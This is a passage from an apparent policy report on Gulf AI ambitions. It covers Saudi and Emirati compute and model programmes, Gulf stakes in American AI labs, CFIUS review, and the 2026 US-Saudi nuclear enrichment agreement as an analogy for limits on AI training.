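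The condition should help Humain fill its data centres, a task that may be difficult after Iran's attacks on Amazon. It also carries a financial risk. If Humain invests $100 million in a start-up that spends $30 million of it on Humain's computers, Humain records $30 million of revenue that came from its own investment. Investors in a share sale would need to know how much of the demand Humain had funded itself.

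The condition would do less to build Saudi expertise. A company can satisfy it by renting computers without sending staff, or by opening a sales office in Riyadh. Amin has not publicly asked for model weights, training methods or places for Saudi engineers on research teams. Those would matter more than rent to a state trying to buy its way to the frontier, although Humain could negotiate for them privately with individual companies.

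### Saudi Arabia compared with the UAE

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Models | K2 and Falcon, with several large models trained from scratch | ALLaM, plus a larger Arabic model commissioned with MiniMax |
| American chips | No licence for ministries, or for G42 until April 2027 | Licence needed for Humain's purchases |
| Data centres | About 414 MW, with a 5 GW campus planned | 467 MW, with 3 GW planned by 2030 |
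| Finance | $2.9 trillion in state-owned investors, $49 billion in MGX's first fund | More than $900 billion in PIF, which is cutting back |
| Chinese ties | G42 gave up Chinese hardware and shares, MBZUAI still learns from Chinese models | No comparable public break, and a Chinese partner for its largest model |

Abu Dhabi is ahead on almost everything a frontier programme needs. Saudi Arabia has slightly more data centre capacity, but Hancock cites 12 watts per resident, against about 50 in the UAE. Saudi Arabia's clearest advantages are its larger population and its land.

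Ties to China could do Saudi Arabia more harm than they do the UAE. Kahn noted American concern about the kingdom's defence technology agreements with China and about Saudi companies' open use of Chinese models. His example was Aramco, which uses DeepSeek's models and now owns nearly half of Humain. Using Chinese weights does not give China any American chips, but the officials who decide on Humain's licences may not distinguish between the two. The November 2026 rule on remote access could also restrict a future joint project in which MiniMax trained a large model on American chips in Saudi Arabia.

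Humain is clearer evidence than Abu Dhabi's institutions for the first reading of Gulf ambitions, that income and access are enough. Its next large batch of Nvidia chips would go mostly to an American customer. It relies on xAI for its national AI system and on MiniMax for its largest Arabic model, and it asks the companies it funds for business more than for knowledge. The Mistral agreement and the launch statement's promise of technology transfer are evidence against that reading, but neither has yet led to a large training run by a Saudi team.

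Saudi Arabia may still want to be a major AI developer but lack the means for now. Its restraint has coincided with a budget deficit, slow chip approvals and a shortage of experienced researchers, and any of these could ease. *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) describes Humain as a bet that the kingdom can join the United States and China as an AI superpower, which is hard to reconcile with permanently renting out computing capacity to others. It would be much more plausible that Saudi Arabia still has this ambition if Humain kept its own chips for a large training run, hired the people to carry it out and accepted lower rental income.

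## Gulf shareholdings in American AI companies

Only a few Gulf stakes in frontier AI developers have a publicly known size, including Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though probably no more than a few per cent of any of them. The shares make money if the companies succeed, and they can help the owner's country win business, but they do not normally give the owner any right to the companies' models or research.

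### The known stakes

MGX owns shares in all three companies. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and has bought more shares several times since, most prominently in the $122 billion round that closed at the end of March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of that money, and the round valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026)). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX was one of five firms leading a further investment of about $10 billion. MGX therefore probably bought less than 1% of OpenAI in that round.

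OpenAI returned to Abu Dhabi for funding in October, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Emirati funds discussed investing a combined total of up to $10 billion (RYT9's *OpenAI เจรจากองทุน UAE ระดมทุนรอบใหม่ 3 หมื่นล้านดอลลาร์*). OpenAI had set that valuation itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, but a month later it sought at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported on 6 November that an Emirati group including MGX would be the largest investor. The first $11 billion arrived that day, though the sources quoted by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, did not name the investors. At the lower valuation, the full $10 billion from the Emirati funds would buy only 0.8% of OpenAI.

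Abu Dhabi's first known purchase of Anthropic shares was in March 2024, when a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of them from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MGX later co-led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion, joined another round at $965 billion and bought more shares in Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026. An MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealised gain at about $20 billion, based on the first day's closing price of $97.17 (Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*).

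That figure allows a rough estimate of the stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the sale price of $83 a share, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and so about $1.75 trillion at the closing price. MGX's shares must be worth more than the gain on them, which equalled 1.1% of the company's value. If MGX had bought every share at the price of the $965 billion round, its holding would have been worth about $45 billion, or 2.6% of the company, ignoring new shares issued since. It bought some shares more cheaply, so its stake is probably between 1.1% and 2.6%.

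A prospectus has to name shareholders with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a fund with a stake this size need not be named unless it is selling shares. Anthropic's largest corporate investors own far more. The company expected Amazon to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the sale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested in Anthropic in 2025 and again in the $65 billion round of 2026 (Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). It also joined MGX and Humain in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI and called itself "a significant minority shareholder" (Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). At xAI's reported valuation of about $230 billion, that was little more than 1% of the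 company. SpaceX then took over xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and Humain's shares became about 0.24% of it (The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia's Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*). At the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX reportedly sought in its public offering (cited by Verdict), the stake would be worth about $4.2 billion.

Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, put about $800 million into xAI in 2024. It received more shares when xAI merged with the social network X, in which it was already a large investor. PIF does not appear to have announced a direct stake in any of the three developers, but it owns 51% of Humain and about 17% of Kingdom Holding.

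| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Several purchases since 2024, size undisclosed | Roughly 1% to 3% | Joined the January 2026 round, size undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Not known | Purchases in 2025 and 2026, size undisclosed | Joined the January 2026 round, size undisclosed |
| Humain | Not known | Not known | $3 billion, about 0.24% of SpaceX |
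| Kingdom Holding | Not known | Not known | About $800 million, plus shares from the X merger |
| PIF | Not known | Not known | Only through Humain and Kingdom Holding |

### What a minority shareholder gets

Shareholders gain when the share price rises and may receive dividends, though young technology companies rarely pay them. Large investors in a private company usually negotiate information rights, which entitle them to regular accounts and budgets, and the right to buy enough of each new share issue to keep their percentage. Standard contracts let the company withhold trade secrets. These special rights normally end when the company lists its shares, so MGX may now see little more of Anthropic's finances than the public does.

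MGX has almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Ordinary shares have one vote each, while another class, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, has none. On the estimate above, MGX would have at most about 2% of the votes. The other two developers are no easier to influence through shares, since a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and Musk controls SpaceX.

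Shares also don't entitle their owner to a copy of a model's weights. The model belongs to the company, so a fund that owns 2% of Anthropic has no right to any part of Claude. An investor who wants the technology needs a separate contract. Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, had such a contract, and the 2025 version gave it rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. But Microsoft had been OpenAI's main supplier of computing power for years and had invested when few others would.

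Big investors can also attach conditions to their money. Amazon made $35 billion of its latest OpenAI investment depend on a public listing or a technical milestone. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). No Gulf fund is publicly known to have obtained technical rights in this way. MGX would be an awkward partner for such a deal because it has invested in three rivals, each of which would worry about its secrets reaching the others. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked its investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI (Arabian Business), but MGX later funded both.

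Commercial ties are easier to get. Humain's investment in xAI accompanied the plan for a Saudi data centre and the national deployment of Grok. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and investment institutions while funds from the region were discussing its next funding round. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI would probably have wanted these customers anyway.

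### American review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block or reverse one. CFIUS originally reviewed only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American company. A 2018 law extended its powers to smaller stakes in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier laboratory probably qualifies, if only because its chatbot collects sensitive personal data from millions of users.

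For such a company, the rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. CFIUS can review even a 1% purchase if it gives the foreign investor access to important non-public technical information, a seat on the board or the right to observe its meetings, or a role in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares. Accounts and sales figures do not count as technical information. A Gulf fund can therefore usually buy shares without a review if it stays passive, but asking for technical briefings could lead to months of delay and conditions on the deal.

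Washington has enforced these limits against Saudi Arabia. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had forced Prosperity7, Saudi Aramco's venture capital fund, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American chip designer that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed. Aramco now owns 49% of Humain, so the forced sale would be an obvious precedent if Humain asked an American laboratory for technical rights.

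Abu Dhabi may get easier treatment. In February 2025 the Trump administration promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from China, so G42's break with Chinese suppliers could also help MGX. A faster review would still examine any request for technical access.

CFIUS has less authority over model weights sold under an ordinary contract, because its powers concern investments. Export law would apply instead. BIS has repealed the diffusion rule's controls on weights, but the US government could quickly impose new ones. For now, the bigger obstacle is probably that no leading American laboratory wants to hand over its weights, which are its most valuable asset.

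### The laboratories' debate about Gulf money

Anthropic has had the most public argument over whether to accept Gulf money. In 2024 it declined Saudi investment, according to CNBC reporting cited by The American Bazaar, but it did not stop Mubadala from buying Anthropic shares from FTX. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position."

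Amodei estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle for a business to follow. Particle's *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic planned to limit the investors' influence by offering narrow, purely financial deals. Amodei's argument relies on the belief that a safety-minded company can do more good at the frontier than behind it, which is also Anthropic's reason for building frontier models.

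Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its principles under pressure. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with the company's founding commitment to ethical AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared it with Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A more practical objection is that a company hoping for more investment has a reason not to offend its current investors, even if their contracts give them no formal power. For example, Anthropic had opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, and its investors there would prefer it to keep quiet about that.

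Later events support parts of both arguments. MGX's $20 billion gain confirms that Anthropic's success would enrich Abu Dhabi's rulers. Anthropic's need for their money looks weaker in hindsight. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the time of its filing the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Even if MGX had supplied $25 billion, the most the estimate of its stake allows, Anthropic could have returned it all and kept more than $100 billion. However, Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, and the company has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

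The worry about influence now applies more to OpenAI. It has promised more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, has put off its public listing until 2027, and had to lower its price in a funding round that Emirati investors were expected to lead. OpenAI has publicly expressed less discomfort than Anthropic about such partnerships, and presents them as a way to spread AI built on democratic values.

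### How restraint would change the value of a stake

Two kinds of agreement could have opposite effects on the value of these shares. A fund's 2% stake in Anthropic, which is within the range estimated for MGX, would be worth $30 billion at the public share sale's valuation of $1.5 trillion.

In the first scenario, governments allow only a few licensed companies to train frontier models, and Anthropic is one of them. If investors had expected five companies to divide the market equally and the rule left three, each remaining company's share would rise from 20% to 33%. Slower progress might reduce the market's total profits by a fifth, but Anthropic's profits would still be a third higher than expected (0.8 × 33.3 ÷ 20 = 1.33), and the fund's stake would rise to about $40 billion.

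A halt on all new frontier training would instead lower the stake's value. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so investors were paying 22 times annual revenue, largely in the hope of better models. If they valued Anthropic like an ordinary software company, at eight times revenue, it would be worth about $540 billion and the stake about $11 billion.

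| | Value of a 2% stake | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $30 billion | |
| Three licensed companies, including Anthropic | $40 billion | +$10 billion |
| Halt on new frontier training | $11 billion | −$19 billion |

The multiple of eight is a guess, and it could be too low. Customers would keep finding uses for existing models, and Anthropic would save the cost of training new ones. But competitors still below the limit would catch up, which would push prices down. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also suggests a steep fall. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and a halt would stop that, though it would stop rivals from doing the same.

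On these figures, a fund that expected negotiations to end in either licensing or a halt would welcome them only if it thought the chance of a halt was below about 34%. Gulf shareholders therefore have a financial reason to support licensing and oppose a halt. MGX has a stronger reason than Humain because it has invested in three likely candidates for a licence, and Humain in only one. Governments could remove much of the gain from licensing by capping the licensed companies' prices or taxing their profits.

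However, a loss of $19 billion would be less than 1% of the $2.9 trillion held by the UAE's state-owned investors, so this stake alone would be unlikely to decide the country's position on an agreement. Similar losses on OpenAI, SpaceX and data centres would matter more.

### Whether shares can replace a capability

Shares are probably a better source of income for a Gulf state than its own frontier programme. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic would pay for about twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's, even if each cost $1 billion. A national model that finished behind the leaders might earn very little. Owning shares in several competitors also means Abu Dhabi does not have to guess which will win.

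Shareholdings are a poor replacement for a domestic model as insurance against losing access. If the US government ordered OpenAI to stop serving Emirati ministries, MGX's shares would not oblige the company to continue, and the government could freeze the shares at the same time. A domestic model such as K2 Horizon would keep running.

Shares can still complement a domestic programme. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Doubles Down on AI* describes Sheikh Tahnoon as the chair of MGX's board. He also chairs G42, so he can discuss investment, data centres and government contracts with the same American executives. That should help Abu Dhabi get early access to products and attract tenants for its data centres. Abu Dhabi could also sell its shares later to fund a frontier programme, if it could find the chips and researchers to spend the money on.

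MGX seems to behave mostly like a financial investor. It bought more Anthropic shares in the public sale, which gives buyers no privileged access to the company, and its spokesperson explained the repeated purchases in terms of the average price paid. It has also invested in the data software company Databricks and the drug designer Isomorphic Labs, whereas a government trying to enter frontier research through investments would more likely concentrate its money on one laboratory. MGX also plans up to 3 GW of computing in France with Mistral and a state bank, and Mistral will get priority in using it.

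Humain's stake is more of a commercial tie, since xAI is also its tenant and supplier. But a 0.24% holding in SpaceX gives Humain little power over either relationship, and the Saudi state has no publicly known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's need for money gives Abu Dhabi its best chance to ask for more than a return. The Circuit reported that MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, enough to make it a regular source of funds for a company with OpenAI's spending commitments. MGX could use that position to seek a guaranteed supply of computing power or a copy of a model that Emirati staff could run without OpenAI's permission. Seeking a copy of a model would be much stronger evidence that Abu Dhabi wanted an independent capability, and it would probably lead CFIUS to review the deal.

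## Saudi Arabia's insistence on a right to enrich uranium

Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power station, but for more than a decade it has refused to promise the United States that it will never enrich uranium. The UAE made that promise in 2009. Nobody appears to have asked either government to give up training frontier models, so their answers on uranium are the closest evidence of how they might respond to such a request.

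### How the same plant can fuel a reactor or a bomb

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. To raise the proportion, an enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, cylinders that rotate so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One centrifuge raises the proportion only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a chain.

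Most of the work comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 5%, the plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 140. Removing another 105 brings the proportion to 20%, and removing 27 more brings it to 90%. The exact effort also depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. If the waste still contains 0.3%, the standard formula for separation work gives these figures:

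| Uranium-235 | Main use | Share of the work towards 90% already done | Amount needed for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0% | 6.1 tonnes |
| 5% | Power reactors | 71% | 530 kg |
| 20% | Research reactors and some advanced designs | 90% | 126 kg |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% | 28 kg |

A large reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of new fuel a year. In ten days, a plant just big enough to supply it could make 530 kg of uranium enriched to 5%. In principle, the same centrifuges could enrich that to 90% in four more days. The operators would need longer in practice, because they would have to reconnect the centrifuges and turn the gas into metal. Inspectors at a declared plant would probably notice. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, creates a similar risk, so negotiators usually deal with enrichment and reprocessing together.

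### What a 123 agreement requires

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can sell that country reactors or nuclear fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists nine conditions the partner must normally accept. These include international inspection of all its nuclear material, no military use of what it receives, and American consent before it enriches or reprocesses any material covered by the agreement.

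The consent rule does not stop a state from enriching other uranium with equipment from another supplier. Washington has sometimes asked for a promise to give up all enrichment and reprocessing, which American politicians call the gold standard. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet this standard, according to Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026).

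The United States also usually asks its partners to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection rules. Ordinary inspections cover places where a state has declared nuclear material. In the early 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from such inspections, and in 1997 it finished the protocol. It lets inspectors visit sites without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up signs of secret activity elsewhere. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, but 144 states have ratified one.

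### The Emirati promise and its equal-terms clause

The UAE announced in 2008 that it wanted nuclear power and would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Its 123 agreement with the United States, which took effect in December 2009, made the promise binding, and an Emirati law also banned both activities inside the country. Later that month Abu Dhabi ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium. They now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, using uranium enriched abroad.

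The UAE gave up little in practice by promising not to enrich uranium, since it had no enrichment programme. The promise also helped reassure Washington about the UAE, through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had smuggled centrifuge parts.

The UAE protected itself in case other states in the region refused to match its promise not to enrich. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States agreed to give the UAE terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own. The clause does not automatically release the UAE from its promise, and Washington could draw out the talks.

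The UAE was reconsidering its promise not to enrich uranium well before the Saudi deal. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme but kept the ability to enrich to 3.67%. Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise. The Emirati government did not act on this, and the promise still stands.

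### The Saudi demand

In 2017 the Saudi government approved a plan that includes two large reactors. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium for domestic use and export.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the best-known Saudi statement about nuclear weapons in March 2018, when he told the American broadcaster CBS that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". Adel al-Jubeir, then foreign minister, repeated the point that June. In 2022 a later foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, said that "all bets are off" if Iran got an operational weapon.

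Saudi Arabia bases its claim to a right to enrich uranium on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* by J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby group in Washington. The treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", but does not mention enrichment. American governments have long denied that this wording includes a specific right to enrich, while Iran, like Saudi Arabia, interprets it as including one.

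### The agreement of July 2026

The two governments announced the end of negotiations on 18 November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington. The White House said American companies would be the kingdom's nuclear "partners of choice" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). The joint declaration did not publicly settle the terms. About a week later, the Trump administration sent Congress the report required to proceed without an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* explains that this report already mentioned enrichment as a possible area of cooperation.

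The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed two days later. Under the 30-year agreement, Saudi Arabia could buy American reactors and fuel. It would need American approval to reprocess used fuel from those reactors, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank.

Uranium covered by the US-Saudi agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study of whether a Saudi plant would make commercial sense. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5%, but the two governments could raise the limit to 20% after a further study. That level is much closer to weapons-grade than the 2015 deal allowed Iran to go. The United States would not hand over centrifuge designs, and press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run.

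Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another country after ten years if the study concludes against it. The published text does not include this provision, which may be in one of two confidential letters sent to Congress with the agreement. If the report is accurate, Saudi Arabia has agreed to delay enrichment without giving up the right to it.

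President Trump has described the deal differently. According to the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026), he wrote the day after the announcement that there would be no enrichment, and his ambassador to the United Nations, Michael Waltz, repeated this. Wright said only that the kingdom had no near-term reason to enrich because it did not yet have a reactor, and the deal's text fits his version better than Trump's.

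| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a joint study and written American agreement |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Needs American approval for covered material |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Across the whole nuclear programme | Only at sites used for American-Saudi cooperation |

### Inspection under the Saudi agreement

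Saudi Arabia did not fully accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement until 2024. Before then it used a simpler arrangement meant for states with almost no nuclear material, which exempted it from most inspections. Under a separate agreement with the United States, the IAEA would get extra powers at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could get access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already at the site. Saudi Arabia would also have to declare its plans for the next ten years.

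The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has praised these additional measures. They would help inspectors catch the diversion of material from a declared plant, but would do much less to help them find a secret one. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that inspectors would have no guaranteed access to undeclared sites, uranium mines or centrifuge workshops that hold no uranium. The association opposes the deal, but the agreement's own text limits the measures to covered sites.

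Wright defended the omission by saying that only two American partners had accepted the Additional Protocol. Menton replied that all but two had accepted it, and that the exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, inspect each other through a joint agency.

The administration's better argument is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from Russia or China with fewer conditions. Both could sell it reactors, but they have shown little interest in exporting enrichment plants. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose voluntary guidelines have since 2011 made an Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent a condition for such sales. By waiving that condition itself, Washington makes it harder to hold other suppliers to it.

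### Congress and the war with Iran

The agreement went to Congress on 24 August 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto the resolution. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced such a resolution in October. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters report of 2 December, said the senators expected a vote within about a week and would probably lose.

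AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect later in December. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could still add conditions to exports. Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel through the Abraham Accords, although the agreement does not mention this.

Critics objected that the United States had bombed Iran partly to stop it enriching uranium and was now offering Iran's rival a path to enrichment. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four Democratic lawmakers called this a fundamental contradiction. The two cases differ because Iran had enriched uranium to 60% and hidden facilities from inspectors, while there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations. The Saudi deal may still make a deal with Iran harder to reach. Trump has suggested that Iran stop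 enriching for 15 to 20 years, but Iran has long refused restrictions that other non-nuclear states do not face.

The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues that many of the states Iran attacked in 2026 will conclude that they need a nuclear deterrent of their own. But a Saudi enrichment plant could itself become a target. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the Houthis have attacked Saudi infrastructure, including the kingdom's largest refinery. The war therefore gave Saudi Arabia more reason to keep the option of enriching uranium, but also a reason to wait before building a plant.

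### Why Saudi Arabia wants the right

The crown prince's words suggest that Saudi Arabia wants the right to enrich as a hedge against Iran. The kingdom also owns Chinese ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. An American-run plant under inspection would be a poor place to make a bomb, but Saudi staff could learn from it, and a future government could seize it. The strongest evidence for hedging is the kingdom's refusal to accept the Additional Protocol. The protocol would not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching, so a state that wanted only reactor fuel would have little reason to resist it. But Brazil has resisted it for years without building a bomb, so the refusal does not prove that Saudi Arabia intends to build one.

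Saudi officials more often argue that a country with its own uranium ore should be able to process it and sell the fuel. But a 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called the known Saudi deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Even good deposits would not require an enrichment plant, since Kazakhstan and Australia mine large amounts of uranium and leave the enriching to others. Menton notes that most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. Demand for enriched uranium could grow if many countries build reactors, but Saudi Arabia has not yet ordered its first reactor and has plenty of time to decide whether to enrich.

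A desire for equal treatment is a more convincing explanation. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and the 2015 deal allowed Iran to do so. Only two of Washington's 26 current agreements require the full renunciation. Accepting it would have given Saudi Arabia a permanently lower status than Iran, its main rival. But a desire for equal treatment cannot explain why Saudi Arabia resists inspections that 144 other states accept.

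Saudi Arabia may also insist on the right to enrich because it can use that right in bargaining. Brookings noted during the Biden administration that nuclear cooperation was one of the kingdom's conditions for recognising Israel. FDD (2026) reported that the Trump administration had hinted that the Saudis might otherwise seek the technology from China. When Trump demanded recognition of Israel in July, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait for him to give way. He then sent the agreement to Congress without that condition, though the White House still insists on recognition.

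Saudi Arabia has rejected the "gold standard", a pledge not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, through more than ten years of talks, even though this has delayed its reactors. If it wanted the right to enrich only as a bargaining chip, it would probably have traded it away by now. Wanting equal treatment and hedging together explain the refusal better, and a reputation for patience has improved the terms. Wanting to use its uranium deposits explains the refusal least well, and is the only one of the four motives that requires building an enrichment plant. Even an unused right can give a state equal status, bargaining power and some deterrence, because Iran has to consider what Saudi Arabia might do later.

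An enrichment plant costs billions of dollars, attracts inspectors and gives enemies a target, while keeping the legal right to build one costs almost nothing. Saudi Arabia can therefore leave that right unused for decades and still have good reasons not to sign it away.

### How the two answers might carry over to AI

Saudi Arabia's behaviour in AI today resembles its position on enrichment. Humain rents out computers, buys models from others and has not attempted a frontier training run. This does not imply that Riyadh would accept a permanent ban on such runs. The kingdom could reasonably say that it has no plan to train a frontier model but would do so if Iran or Israel did. Its present training runs indicate how much a restraint agreement would limit it this year, but a permanent promise would also bind later governments that may have more money, more researchers or a worse relationship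 with Washington.

The UAE's history is more encouraging for negotiators. It had no uranium enrichment program and agreed not to start one, accepted strict inspection and got four reactors. Its break with Chinese chip suppliers followed a similar pattern. But neither bargain required the UAE to give up something it was already doing and valued. An AI agreement with a low limit on training compute would, because Abu Dhabi has trained large models for three years.

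The equal-terms clause probably made it easier for the UAE to go first. It also ties the Emirati agreement to every later one in the region. Under its wording, the UAE could ask for new talks before any Saudi plant is built, because even a path to enrichment is a better term than a ban. The UAE does not appear to have done so yet, and its domestic ban would remain until it changed the law. Washington has meanwhile dropped its opposition to enrichment in South Korea, so other countries can cite South Korea's terms as well as Saudi Arabia's.

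The same could happen with a limit on training compute. If both Gulf states accepted a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and Saudi Arabia later negotiated 10²⁶, the UAE could claim the higher limit too, and it already has a team and a growing stock of chips to make use of it. A concession that looked harmless when made to the less capable state would then benefit the more capable one. The uranium case is similar, since Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and the UAE has four.

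WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* quotes Representative Brad Sherman, who wanted Congress to hold Saudi Arabia to the terms the UAE had accepted. A state that signs first can set the standard for its neighbours, but only if the stronger power refuses to make exceptions. In July 2026 Washington made exceptions for Saudi Arabia on uranium and for the UAE on chips, so each state can now ask for the favourable term the other received.

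A time limit might get around the problem. Robert Einhorn, a former American nuclear negotiator, proposed that Saudi Arabia give up enrichment for 15 years instead of forever. The editorial *Will the U.S. Help the Saudis Get a Nuclear Weapon?* describes this compromise as worth considering if stricter terms failed. The reported ten-year wait in the 2026 deal is a weaker version of this. A temporary limit on AI training would also be easier to sign than a permanent one, though it would have to last long enough to be useful.

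Inspectors who could visit only data centres built with American partners would miss a cluster of Chinese chips elsewhere in the kingdom, just as nuclear inspectors limited to the sites covered by the deal could miss a Saudi centrifuge workshop. Saudi Arabia is also poorly prepared to track such equipment itself. The American government's assessment of the nuclear deal found that the kingdom lacks comprehensive controls on exports and on dual-use goods, which in many countries include advanced chips.

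### Where the comparison fails

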